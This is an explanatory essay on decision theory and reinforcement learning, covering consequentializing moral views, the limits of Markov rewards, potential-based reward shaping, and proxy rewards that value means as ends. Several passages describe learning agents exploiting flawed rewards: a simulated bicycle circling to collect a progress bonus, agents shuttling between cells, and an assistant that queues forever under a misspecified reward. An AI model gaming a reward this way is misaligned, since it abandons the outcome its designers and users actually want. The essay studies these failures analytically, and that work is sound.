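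Her ranking also changes from day to day. Suppose that on Monday she learns that she will kill two people on Wednesday unless she kills one on Tuesday. Both dates are in the future, so on Monday the Tuesday killing scores −10 and the Wednesday killings −20, and she prefers to kill on Tuesday. On Tuesday, killing that day scores −100, so she refuses. She might pay on Monday to commit herself to the plan and pay again on Tuesday to get out of it, although she has learned nothing new and her moral view has not changed.

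With these weights, she would also kill one person to prevent 101 killings by others. An absolute prohibition needs a stronger weighting. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, a paper on the method, translates an absolute ban on lying into roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the woman does the same with killing, even a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone has infinite expected disvalue, so driving to work is as bad as murder. Her ranking also violates the continuity axiom. She ranks a broken arm between a pleasant day and killing someone, so the axiom requires some gamble between the pleasant day and the killing to be exactly as good as the broken arm. But every such gamble is worse, however small the chance of the killing.

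### Moral views that resist the method

If every moral view were a form of consequentialism, consequentialism would say nothing. The philosopher Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some views cannot take this form. He treats outcomes as whole possible worlds and counts a view as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right acts are always those with the top-ranked outcomes. He proves that a view meets this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

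- **Agent neutrality:** which of the available worlds it is right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if one world is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one is never right when the other is available.

Side constraints violate agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world Ann violates a right and Bob does not, and in another Bob does and Ann does not. Ann ought to choose the world in which Bob is the violator, and Bob ought to choose the other. A natural reply is to give each a separate ranking. Brown considers an analogy with two runners who share the goal of winning, although each achieves it by beating the other. Perhaps Ann and Bob likewise share the goal of respecting rights.

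Brown objects that there would then be too many rankings. Ann's ranking compares her options and Bob's compares his, but no decision depends on whether a world as seen by Ann is better than a world as seen by Bob. Reversing such comparisons therefore gives a different overall ranking with the same verdicts. Brown's definition requires exactly one ranking, so the view still fails. This objection is serious for the claim that everyone ought to maximise a single thing called the good, but much less so for the claim that the woman who refuses to kill has a utility function, because decision theory already gives each person a separate one and doesn't require comparing them.

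Moral dilemmas are a harder case. If breaking a promise is always wrong, someone who has promised the same evening to two friends will do wrong whatever he does. But any complete ranking of a finite number of options has at least one at the top, and consequentialism counts that option as right. Saying that the options are incomparable, like the egg and the album, does not avoid this, because Brown argues that an option is among the best if no other option is better. A guide who promised visitors one of Britain's most impressive sights can take them to Salisbury Cathedral if no sight is more impressive, even if the cathedral and Stonehenge cannot be compared.

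Brown illustrates violations of dominance with a view on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. It gives these verdicts in two situations:

| Well-being in the world | When the best alternative has 120 | When the best alternative has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Right | Not available |
| 100 | Right | Right |
| 80 | Wrong | Right |
| 60 | Not available | Wrong |

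Bringing about the world with 80 units is wrong in the first situation, where the threshold is 96, and right in the second, where the threshold is 80. No single ranking of worlds can give both verdicts, because the world with 100 units is available in both situations. A proposal by the philosopher Theodore Sider, which lets people sacrifice their own well-being for no overall gain, has the same problem. It permits an act that produces the most total well-being, either for everyone or for everyone except the agent. Suppose the agent can give one unit each to herself and another person, one unit only to the other person, or one unit only to herself. Keeping the unit for herself is wrong when all three options are available. It is right when the first option is unavailable, because the other two have the same total.

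Sen's guest also chooses differently when the menu changes, and comprehensive outcomes would solve this problem too. We could distinguish "80 units when 120 were available" from "80 units when 100 were available". Brown replies that more than one ranking would again fit. But he concedes that agent neutrality would rule nothing out if two agents could never choose the same world. If every outcome includes the chooser, the time and the menu, no outcome ever appears in two different choices, so neither agent neutrality nor dominance rules anything out. We can then assign 1 to every right option and 0 to every wrong one. Unless we insist on a unique ranking, only views that allow moral dilemmas can't be represented this way.

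Brown welcomes the limits he finds because they show that consequentialism has some content. But those limits depend on the same outcome being able to appear in more than one choice, and the repair for the mother and the guest works by making that less likely.

### What the repair costs

When the mother's outcomes recorded only who had the sweet, the toss was one way of getting it to a child. Once they also record how the child got it, the toss is part of what she wants. Her utility function no longer describes an end that she could reach equally well by other means, whereas the commuter could get to work by train or by car.

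The loss is only partial in her case. If she discovers that the coin has two heads, she will look for another coin or draw straws. If a third child arrives, she will want a method that gives each child one chance in three. If instead she finds a second sweet, she will give the two children one each and put the coin away. All this follows if she values an equal chance for children who cannot all have a sweet, and the coin is still only a means to that. Someone who knew her utility function could therefore predict what she would do in situations nobody considered when writing it down.

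Goals and means are less separate for the woman who refuses to kill. Her ranking can still help her compare other ways of saving the five, such as calling the police or warning the five. But the weight of −100 on a killing she commits today comes directly from her refusal to kill today and doesn't describe any further result of refusing, so using the weight to explain the refusal is circular.

Brown allows for this by treating "the good" as a technical term for whatever people ought to maximise. He compares it with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, and which they defined by its role in their theory. On this reading, consequentialism claims only that right acts and best outcomes always go together, not that acts are right because their outcomes are best. That is enough to reproduce the woman's verdicts, but it does not give her reasons for them. She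 would probably say that the person in front of her has a right not to be killed, and would not mention a ranking in which her own killings count a hundred times as much as anyone else's.

Shah's twitching robot is the extreme case, because its utility function includes every movement in the outcome, whereas the mother's adds only one feature. The formal theory sets no limit on how much detail an outcome can include.

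### Which differences should count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how finely outcomes can be distinguished in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care whether a child had a fair chance, so the mother may distinguish giving a sweet after a coin toss from giving it without one. Gustafsson uses a similar rule to stop the recruit from explaining away her circular preferences.

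Broome's rule does not always give a clear answer. The economist Maurice Allais found that many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in that the first adds an 89 per cent chance of $1 million to both options, so independence forbids this combination. We can remove the conflict by distinguishing "nothing" from "nothing, after turning down a certain million". Broome's rule allows this only if it is rational to mind the second outcome more. People who disagree about whether regret is a good reason to mind it more will therefore disagree about whether the choices violate independence.

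The rule also sets no limit for anyone who agrees with David Hume that no preference is irrational in itself. If it can be rational to care about any difference, every difference creates a new outcome, and the axioms again rule nothing out.

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to Broome's rule even if some preferences are irrational. Suppose the mother insists on tossing a coin from an even-numbered year and pays 10p extra to get one. If it is irrational to care about the year, the two tosses count as the same outcome under the rule, so her utility function has to give them the same value and she appears to have wasted 10p. Schwarz would say that she acted exactly as she should, given what she wanted, and that the fault lies in wanting it. Unless her utility function can give the even-year coin a higher value, her strange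 goal will be treated as a failure to pursue her goals.

Schwarz therefore sets no substantial limit on how finely we can describe outcomes, and he accepts that any behaviour will then fit the theory. He thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Economists who define utility over material goods want to predict how people will respond to prices, and their function is useful for this because it leaves out where the goods came from. Philosophers want a general account of how someone should act, whatever their goals, so their utility function has to include everything the person cares about.

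Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the strategy of redescribing outcomes in Sen's and Allais's cases, among others. According to Schwarz, they complain that redescription is unsystematic and disconnected from theories that change the choice rule to deal with politeness, regret or attitudes to risk. He also reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, consider it "utterly unpractical" to model regret by changing the utilities alone. Schwarz answers that any theory has to specify its outcomes, and that there is no special reason to describe them as lists of material goods. He grants that for some purposes it may be easier to keep the simple outcomes and change the rule.

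Schwarz's answer describes the mother well, but it leaves Broome's question open. Broome wants the axioms to show that some people's preferences are irrational, and on Schwarz's account they cannot do this on their own. To criticise the recruit, Schwarz has to say that paying $60 to get her own contract back is a foolish thing to want, which is a judgement about her ends rather than her means.

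## A robot told to keep moving in one direction, and tasks no simple reward can express

A utility function over histories can take account of the mother's coin toss, because the toss is part of the history. Most reinforcement learning programs cannot do this, because their rewards are Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the current step. Suppose a designer tried to reproduce the mother's choices with a Markov reward of 10 for handing over the sweet and 2 for tossing the coin. One toss followed by the sweet would be worth 12, as in her utility function. But every further toss would earn another 2, so an agent with this reward would keep tossing and neither child would get the sweet.

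Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks no Markov reward works. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that has to keep moving in one direction, which can be any of the four. The state is only the robot's position, so exactly four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward gives all four a higher value than every other policy.

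To see why, suppose first that "always right" and "always up" both earn as much as possible from every cell. Then right and up are both best moves everywhere, so a robot that goes up in one cell and right in all the others also earns as much as possible. Now suppose that one of them, say "always right", earns less than the maximum from some cell. By the policy-improvement theorem, we can change its move in a single cell and get a policy that does at least as well from every cell but is no longer one of the four acceptable policies. Either way, some unacceptable policy does at least as well as an acceptable one.

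The failure is less serious if the robot always starts in the same cell and never slips. A designer can then reward rightward moves in the cells to the right of the start, upward moves in the cells above it, and so on. The robot will go straight, and any unacceptable policy that earns as much reward as the four acceptable ones differs from them only in cells the robot never visits. But if the robot can start anywhere, a cell to the right of one starting point is above another, so the robot's position alone does not show which way it was going.

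### Two rooms and two buttons

In a smaller example, a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a green button. Pressing either button sends it to the other room. The task is to press one colour in the first room and the other colour in the second, and it doesn't matter which colour goes with which room.

Let r₁ and g₁ be the rewards for pressing red and green in the first room, and r₂ and g₂ the rewards in the second. The buttons do not affect where the robot goes, so it visits the rooms at the same times under every policy. Let w₁ and w₂ be the discounted number of visits to each room.

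| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | w₁r₁ + w₂g₂ |
| Green | Red | Yes | w₁g₁ + w₂r₂ |
| Red | Red | No | w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ |
| Green | Green | No | w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ |

The first two values add up to w₁(r₁ + g₁) + w₂(r₂ + g₂), and so do the last two. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than the other two. If the designer gives both acceptable policies the highest value, the other two must have that value as well. Abel and colleagues point out that changing the discount or the buttons' effects does not help.

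The designer could easily get the robot to follow either acceptable policy on its own. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other will produce any single policy that depends only on the current state. Shah used almost the same reward for his twitching robot. The difficulty arises because the designer wants to leave the choice of colours open.

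A set of acceptable policies is one of Abel and colleagues' three definitions of a task. A designer could also rank policies, perhaps as great, good and bad, while leaving some unranked. Or the designer could rank histories of a fixed length, for example by preferring those that safely reach a goal within thirty steps. For each definition, there is a task in the two rooms that no Markov reward can express.

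Whether a reward can express a task can depend on whether the acceptable policies have to be equally good. Suppose that every policy is acceptable except pressing green in both rooms. With a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green, the three acceptable policies all score higher than the fourth, and red in both rooms scores highest. But no reward can make the three equal and the fourth worse, because the sums in the table would then be unequal.

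### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method for checking whether a Markov reward can express a given task. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the agent is expected to take a certain action in a certain state. A computer can calculate these weights before anyone has chosen the rewards. "This policy is better than that one" then becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. The method uses linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, to find the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If that margin is above zero, these rewards express the task, and if it isn't, no Markov reward can.

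For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to check only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If the acceptable policies beat all of these, they beat the rest too. The method is fast if rewards can be any number. If the designer may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

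The researchers ran this test on random tasks in small environments, which by default had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. Such an environment has 81 policies, and a typical task was a random pair of them. For each setting, they drew 200 tasks and measured the share that a Markov reward could express. The share was below 100 per cent in nearly every setting. It was higher when the acceptable policies did not have to tie, and it fell as those policies became less alike. The researchers take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived exceptions, though they warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. But nobody is likely to want a random pair of policies, so the results are weak evidence of how often real designers will run into the problem.

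In another experiment, a robot had to cross a small grid that contained a goal and a fire, and it sometimes slipped sideways. Under the two acceptable policies, the robot made only safe sideways moves when it was next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. A learning program quickly found one of these policies when given the rewards from the linear program. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. A Markov reward can therefore specify in some detail how to reach a goal.

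A reward that specifies a way of acting may not carry over to new surroundings. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same two rooms and the same two actions. In the first environment, the first action keeps the robot where it is and the second moves it to the other room. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The task is to take the first action in the first room and the second action in the second room. In the first environment, the robot ends up staying in the first room, so the designer can reward being there. In the second, it ends up staying in the second room, so the designer has to reward being there instead. No reward based only on which room the robot is in works for both. A designer who just wanted the robot in the first room could use the same reward in both environments, and the robot would work out which action to take.

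### When the past may change what comes next

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as policies. They argue that if a goal already specifies what to do in every state, the agent only has to carry it out or rewrite it in another form, which requires little intelligence. They start instead from preferences over histories, and these preferences do not refer to any particular environment.

If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and the reward can depend on the whole history, a reward function always exists. The reward for each step is the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. Suppose that every straight run on the grid has a utility of 1, every run with a turn has 0, and the empty history has 0. The first step then has a reward of 1, the first turn has a reward of −1, and every other step has a reward of 0. The rewards for any run add up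 to its utility. In this form, the reward hypothesis follows almost immediately from the axioms, but the agent or its designer may need to remember everything that has happened.

A fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, is both necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward. They explain it using the case without discounting. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two histories the agent experiences, and one extra step has to come before one of them. The agent must not care which history gets the extra step, even if it much prefers one of them, because the chance of having to take the step is one half either way.

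With discounting, delaying the better history costs more, so the axiom adjusts the odds. If t is the extra step, A and B are the histories and γ is the discount for that step, the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 0, the step is worth nothing and γ is 0.5. The probabilities are then two thirds and one third. The first lottery is worth 2/3 × 5 = 10/3, and the second is worth 1/3 × 10 = 10/3.

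In general, putting the same step before two histories has to multiply the difference between them by γ. To derive a Markov reward from this, let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The utilities of the two lotteries are equal, so after multiplying through by 1 + γ we get

u(t followed by A) = u(t) + γu(A).

The first term depends only on the step, so it can serve as the reward. Repeating the calculation for each later step gives a discounted sum of rewards.

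The two rooms violate this axiom, because green is the better choice in the second room after red in the first, and red is better after green. Since γ cannot be negative, the step before a choice can shrink the difference between two options but not reverse it. The robot on the grid has the same problem, because a step right makes another step right the better next move, and a step up makes another step up better.

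Another of Abel and colleagues' tasks also can't be expressed by any reward, but for a different reason. The robot starts in a room that it will never leave if it presses green, and the only acceptable policy is to press green there and red in the other room. No reward can rank this policy above pressing green in both rooms, because the robot never reaches the other room under either policy. Bowling and colleagues assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce. These two policies produce the same history, so the task violates that assumption before any of the axioms apply. Excluding the task seems right, since nobody watching the robot could tell whether it had done what the designer wanted.

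Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier ranked similar conditions by strength. The weakest is memorylessness: the past never changes which future the agent prefers. It is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ can also be greater than 1. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes γ at 1, so the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. Under the strongest condition, path-obliviousness, the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

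They give chess and freestyle swimming as examples of activities in which only the result matters, and gymnastics and diving as examples in which the whole performance counts. A Markov reward can still take some account of how an agent does something. A gymnastics score fits a Markov reward if judges mark each element of a routine and add up the marks, but not if they give no marks for repeating an element, because they then have to remember which elements the gymnast has already done.

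### Limits and risk

Designers often want an agent to pursue one thing while limiting another. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of other rewards within set limits. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári argued in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that this is often the easiest way for people to specify their problems. In general, no single Markov reward can replace such a goal.

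Bowling and colleagues show that these goals can violate the independence axiom. Their example has two actions, L and R, and the agent chooses twice. We can treat the first reward as parcels delivered and the second as a safety score:

| History | Parcels | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent must deliver as many parcels as possible on average while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Option A is an even chance of RL or RR, which delivers half a parcel on average with an average safety score of 0. Option B is LL for certain, which delivers one parcel with a safety score of −1. Only A meets the safety requirement, so the agent prefers A.

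Now suppose a coin is tossed first. On heads the agent does RR, and on tails it carries out the option it has chosen. With A, it averages a quarter of a parcel and a safety score of 0.5. With B, it averages half a parcel and a safety score of 0. Both meet the limit and B delivers more, so the agent prefers B. Mixing the same third option into both has reversed its preference, which violates independence.

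The same table can illustrate a violation of continuity. Bowling and colleagues mistakenly treat RR as breaking the limit, but the example works with LL instead. An equal chance of LR or RR meets the limit but delivers nothing, so it ranks below A and above LL. Continuity requires some mixture of A and LL to be exactly as good as this middle option. No such mixture exists, because any chance of LL, however small, breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than the middle option, while A alone is better.

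Someone could reject independence and still find the agent's behaviour strange. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent faces its original choice, yet it should now choose B because of what it would have done if the coin had landed heads. Bowling and colleagues think it much harder to accept that the right action can depend on pasts that never happened. Machina might answer, as he did for the mother, that a risk can still matter after it has passed. The constraint also makes more sense for a company that runs a thousand delivery robots. About half of them will get heads, so their safe trips actually happen and offset the risky ones.

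Attitudes to risk can cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Its score is its average total minus three times the variance. If it always takes the extra 1, its average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, for a score of 0.75. If it takes whichever number it did not get the first time, its total is always 1 and the variance is 0, for a score of 1. This better policy depends on the first number, so no Markov reward will produce it unless the state records that number.

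Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and say that adding the earlier reward to the state solves it. That does produce the right behaviour here, but the goal also violates independence, which no amount of memory can fix. The agent prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 0. If we give each option a 50% chance of being replaced by a total of 0, the first has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2, while the second still scores 0. The agent now prefers the second option.

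### Adding memory to the state

Adding memory to the state does solve the grid robot's problem. If the state includes the robot's position and the direction of its last move, the designer can give a reward of 1 for repeating that direction and 0 for turning. In the two rooms, the state can include the last colour the robot pressed, and the designer can reward pressing the other one. For the mother, the state needs to record only whether she has already tossed the coin, so that the first toss earns the extra 2 and later tosses don't.

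Some tasks need much more memory. On a grid of 100 cells, recording the last direction multiplies the number of states by about four. If the robot must never enter the same cell twice, the state has to record which cells it has visited, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of cells. A learning program that has to try actions in each state separately could never finish. Abel and colleagues cite this kind of growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

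One common way to keep the memory small is a reward machine, which has a limited number of internal states and moves between them as the agent completes parts of its task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example in which an agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three tasks in an office in the right order. The machine keeps track of which task comes next. But the environment has to report events such as the completion of a task, so somebody has to define these events and write a function that recognises them. A program can also learn the machine from experience, but this gets harder as the machine grows. In *FORM*'s (2025) method, the program has to consider a number of possible links between states that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. By the paper's formula, going from five states to ten multiplies that number by six.

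Other recent work represents the past as a quantity instead of a list of events. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out axioms for someone whose past affects the value of what comes next. In its example of habit, someone who consumes more today may get used to it, so the same consumption tomorrow brings less satisfaction. Under these axioms, the person's present and future selves still agree about what to do. Preferences can therefore depend on the past without leading to the changes of mind that made the recruit with circular preferences easy to exploit.

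A designer can also keep the state as it is and change how rewards combine. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with new kinds of value for goals such as reaching a target and staying safe afterwards, or reaching two targets. In one test, a simulated F-16 learned to fly into a chosen piece of airspace without crashing afterwards.

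Adding memory has the same weakness as adding detail to outcomes. If the state records everything that has happened, a Markov reward can depend on the whole history, and the fifth axiom no longer rules anything out. The amount of memory a goal needs still shows how much the goal depends on how the agent pursues it. A swimmer needs no memory if the only goal is to touch the wall first. The robot on the grid needs to remember one direction, and Shah's twitching robot may need to remember how far it has got through its sequence of twitches.

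### Whether a single number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel's reward might be survival time, for example, and a kitchen robot's might be how healthily its user eats. They suggested that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

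Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Someone who judges a plan by its lower score will choose the third. No pair of weights ranks that plan first, because with weights that add up to 1, its weighted total is always 4 and at least one of the other plans totals 5 or more.

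Tossing a coin between the first two plans gives an average of 5 on each objective, so an agent that cares only about averages has no reason to choose the third plan. But an animal that needs both food and water every day cannot survive by tossing a coin between them. A single number can still represent the animal's goal, because the smaller of the two totals is a utility function over histories, though a Markov reward would need memory to reproduce it. Vamplew and colleagues' objection is therefore stronger against weighted sums than against single numbers. However, a goal that always puts one objective first, however small the difference, violates continuity, as the absolute ban on killing does, so no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can represent it.

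Their argument about changing goals bears more directly on whether goals and means can be separated. A program that learns from a single reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes, much like the program in the corridor that had only a table of learned values. If a program instead learns how each action will affect each objective, it can switch to a better policy almost immediately when the weights change. Separating the objectives keeps goals separate from means inside the program, but it gives the program more to learn.

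Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution favours reproductive success, but animals have separate drives for food, water, company and sex, and several different signals regulate how much salt they eat. They need to respond to pain immediately but can put off responding to hunger for hours. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single reward could combine these drives. The evidence shows that animals have many internal signals, but as Shah's argument implies, a utility function over histories could still describe the resulting behaviour.

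Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express more goals than one can, but reply that each extra goal violates at least one axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) asks whether we should always accept the axioms. Completeness, for example, requires an agent to compare justice with happiness, and a walk on the beach with breakfast. Someone may have no view about such pairs, like the owner of the egg and the album. The paper recommends keeping rewards, using other ways of describing goals as well, and making clear what a designer gives up by choosing a reward. This seems sensible, because the theorems specify which preferences a Markov reward can represent but cannot show that nobody should have any others.

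In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences and preferences to what sentences mean. On their account, two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same preferences. Different ways of writing down goals can then have different strengths, as different languages do. They mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a range.

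Abel and Ho also give a reason to describe goals separately from behaviour. A rat wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large piece and a small pink one in another. If we average its best routes for the two situations, it may walk straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. If we combine the goals before planning its route, it collects all three.

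## Alice chooses vegetables, and the problem of telling what a person wants from how she pursues it

Alice has an AI assistant that learns what she likes by watching what she chooses. Given a choice between ice cream and vegetables, she takes the vegetables. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give two explanations. Alice may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it but want to be healthy and believe that vegetables will help.

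The assistant needs to know why Alice chooses vegetables. If she likes the taste, vegetables are a terminal goal for her, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, they are an instrumental goal, and it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream. If she eats them for her health but the assistant concludes that she likes the taste, it will learn a proxy reward that values vegetables even when they do nothing for her health.

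Rewarding a means is not always a mistake. In the corridor, a bonus for entering C kept the agent from ever reaching D, but a slightly different bonus would have guided it towards D without changing where it ended up.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A program rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it first gets there, so designers often add rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. By their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres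 around its starting point. It received a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, found a way to reward progress that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, the designer adds

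F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, and it has to give the gain back when it returns.

In the corridor, suppose the designer gives C a potential of 3 and the other cells a potential of 0. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards are now:

| Step | Ordinary reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
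| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| C to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |
| C to D | 10 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 7 |
| B to A | 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 |

Going from B to C and back earns 2.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = 0, so the agent gains nothing by shuttling between them. Going from B to C to D earns 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, the same as before the designer added anything.

The proof that this always works takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

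[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because it collapses to its two ends:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the added rewards change every policy's expected return by the same amount.

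The best policy therefore stays the best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the other policies also keep their order, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that this is true however the environment works. So a designer can give an agent hints without knowing the environment well, and a wrong hint will not change which policy is best.

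The final states need a potential of 0 because no later step can cancel a reward for reaching them. If the designer gave A a potential of 6, stepping from B into A would earn 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4. The agent would keep all of it and go left.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, adding a bonus derived from a potential is the only change that is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant. Any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. The bicycle's bonus was one of these, because it rewarded the program for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for retreating.

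A potential functions as a belief about value rather than as an extra goal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two programs. One starts with no information and receives the added rewards. The other receives only the ordinary rewards but uses the potentials as its initial estimates of value. For several standard learning algorithms, the two make the same updates throughout training. Giving C a potential of 3 therefore has the same effect as starting the program with an estimate that C is worth about 3. The program corrects this estimate as it learns, and the potential never makes C a goal in itself.

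The best potential for each state is its true value. In the corridor, B is worth 9 and C is worth 10. With these potentials, the step from B to C earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and the step from C to D earns 10 − 10 = 0. Stepping left from B earns 5 − 9 = −4, and stepping back from C earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. Every correct move earns 0 and every mistake earns a negative reward, so even an agent that looks only at the next reward will choose correctly.

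### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem is about which policy is best, but a program may learn that policy slowly or not at all. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* on small grids that an agent had to cross while seeing only nearby cells. Some grids had a line of lava with a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward.

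No agent learned its task in any of 20 runs when agents received a bonus for progress but no penalty for retreat. The researchers calculated that an agent could earn about 2, after discounting, by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever, which was about as much as it could earn by reaching the goal. When the added reward came from a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal, agents on the lava grids learned faster than they did without any added reward.

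A potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal gave no clear benefit, and it more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training. The potential rose from −1 at the start of an episode to 0 at the end, whether the agent reached the goal or died. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava therefore earned 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. An agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the rewards it has just received, even though the added rewards came to the same total over a whole episode either way and it had nothing to gain by dying.

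The guarantee also assumes that the potentials stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in many current systems the hints change during training, as the system's estimates improve or people give new feedback.

### A reward for the means that ruins the result

Alice's assistant does something riskier than adding a potential. If it learns that vegetables are good in themselves, it will count a reward every time she eats them and never subtract any of it later. Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments even a small reward for a means leads to the worst possible result. This may be surprising, since we might expect an assistant that values the same means as Alice to act much as she would.

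The example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to move to the instrumental goal, and each try has a small chance, ε, of success. At the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which always succeeds. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number, M, at the terminal goal. The agent should maximise its long-run average reward per step.

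We can picture the three states as ordinary weeks at home, an unpleasant queue for tickets and a concert. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps at home, one in the queue and one at the concert. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over these 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. An agent that joins the queue and stays there forever earns −1 a step, and no policy can do worse.

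Suppose the proxy reward is correct at home and at the concert but gives 1 for the queue instead of −1. The full cycle earns 21 over 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying in the queue earns 1 a step, so an agent that maximises the proxy will queue forever. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the queue has the same effect, because the agent can collect it at every step. No policy can spend more than about one step in 102 at the concert, so even a reward of 20 there adds little to the average.

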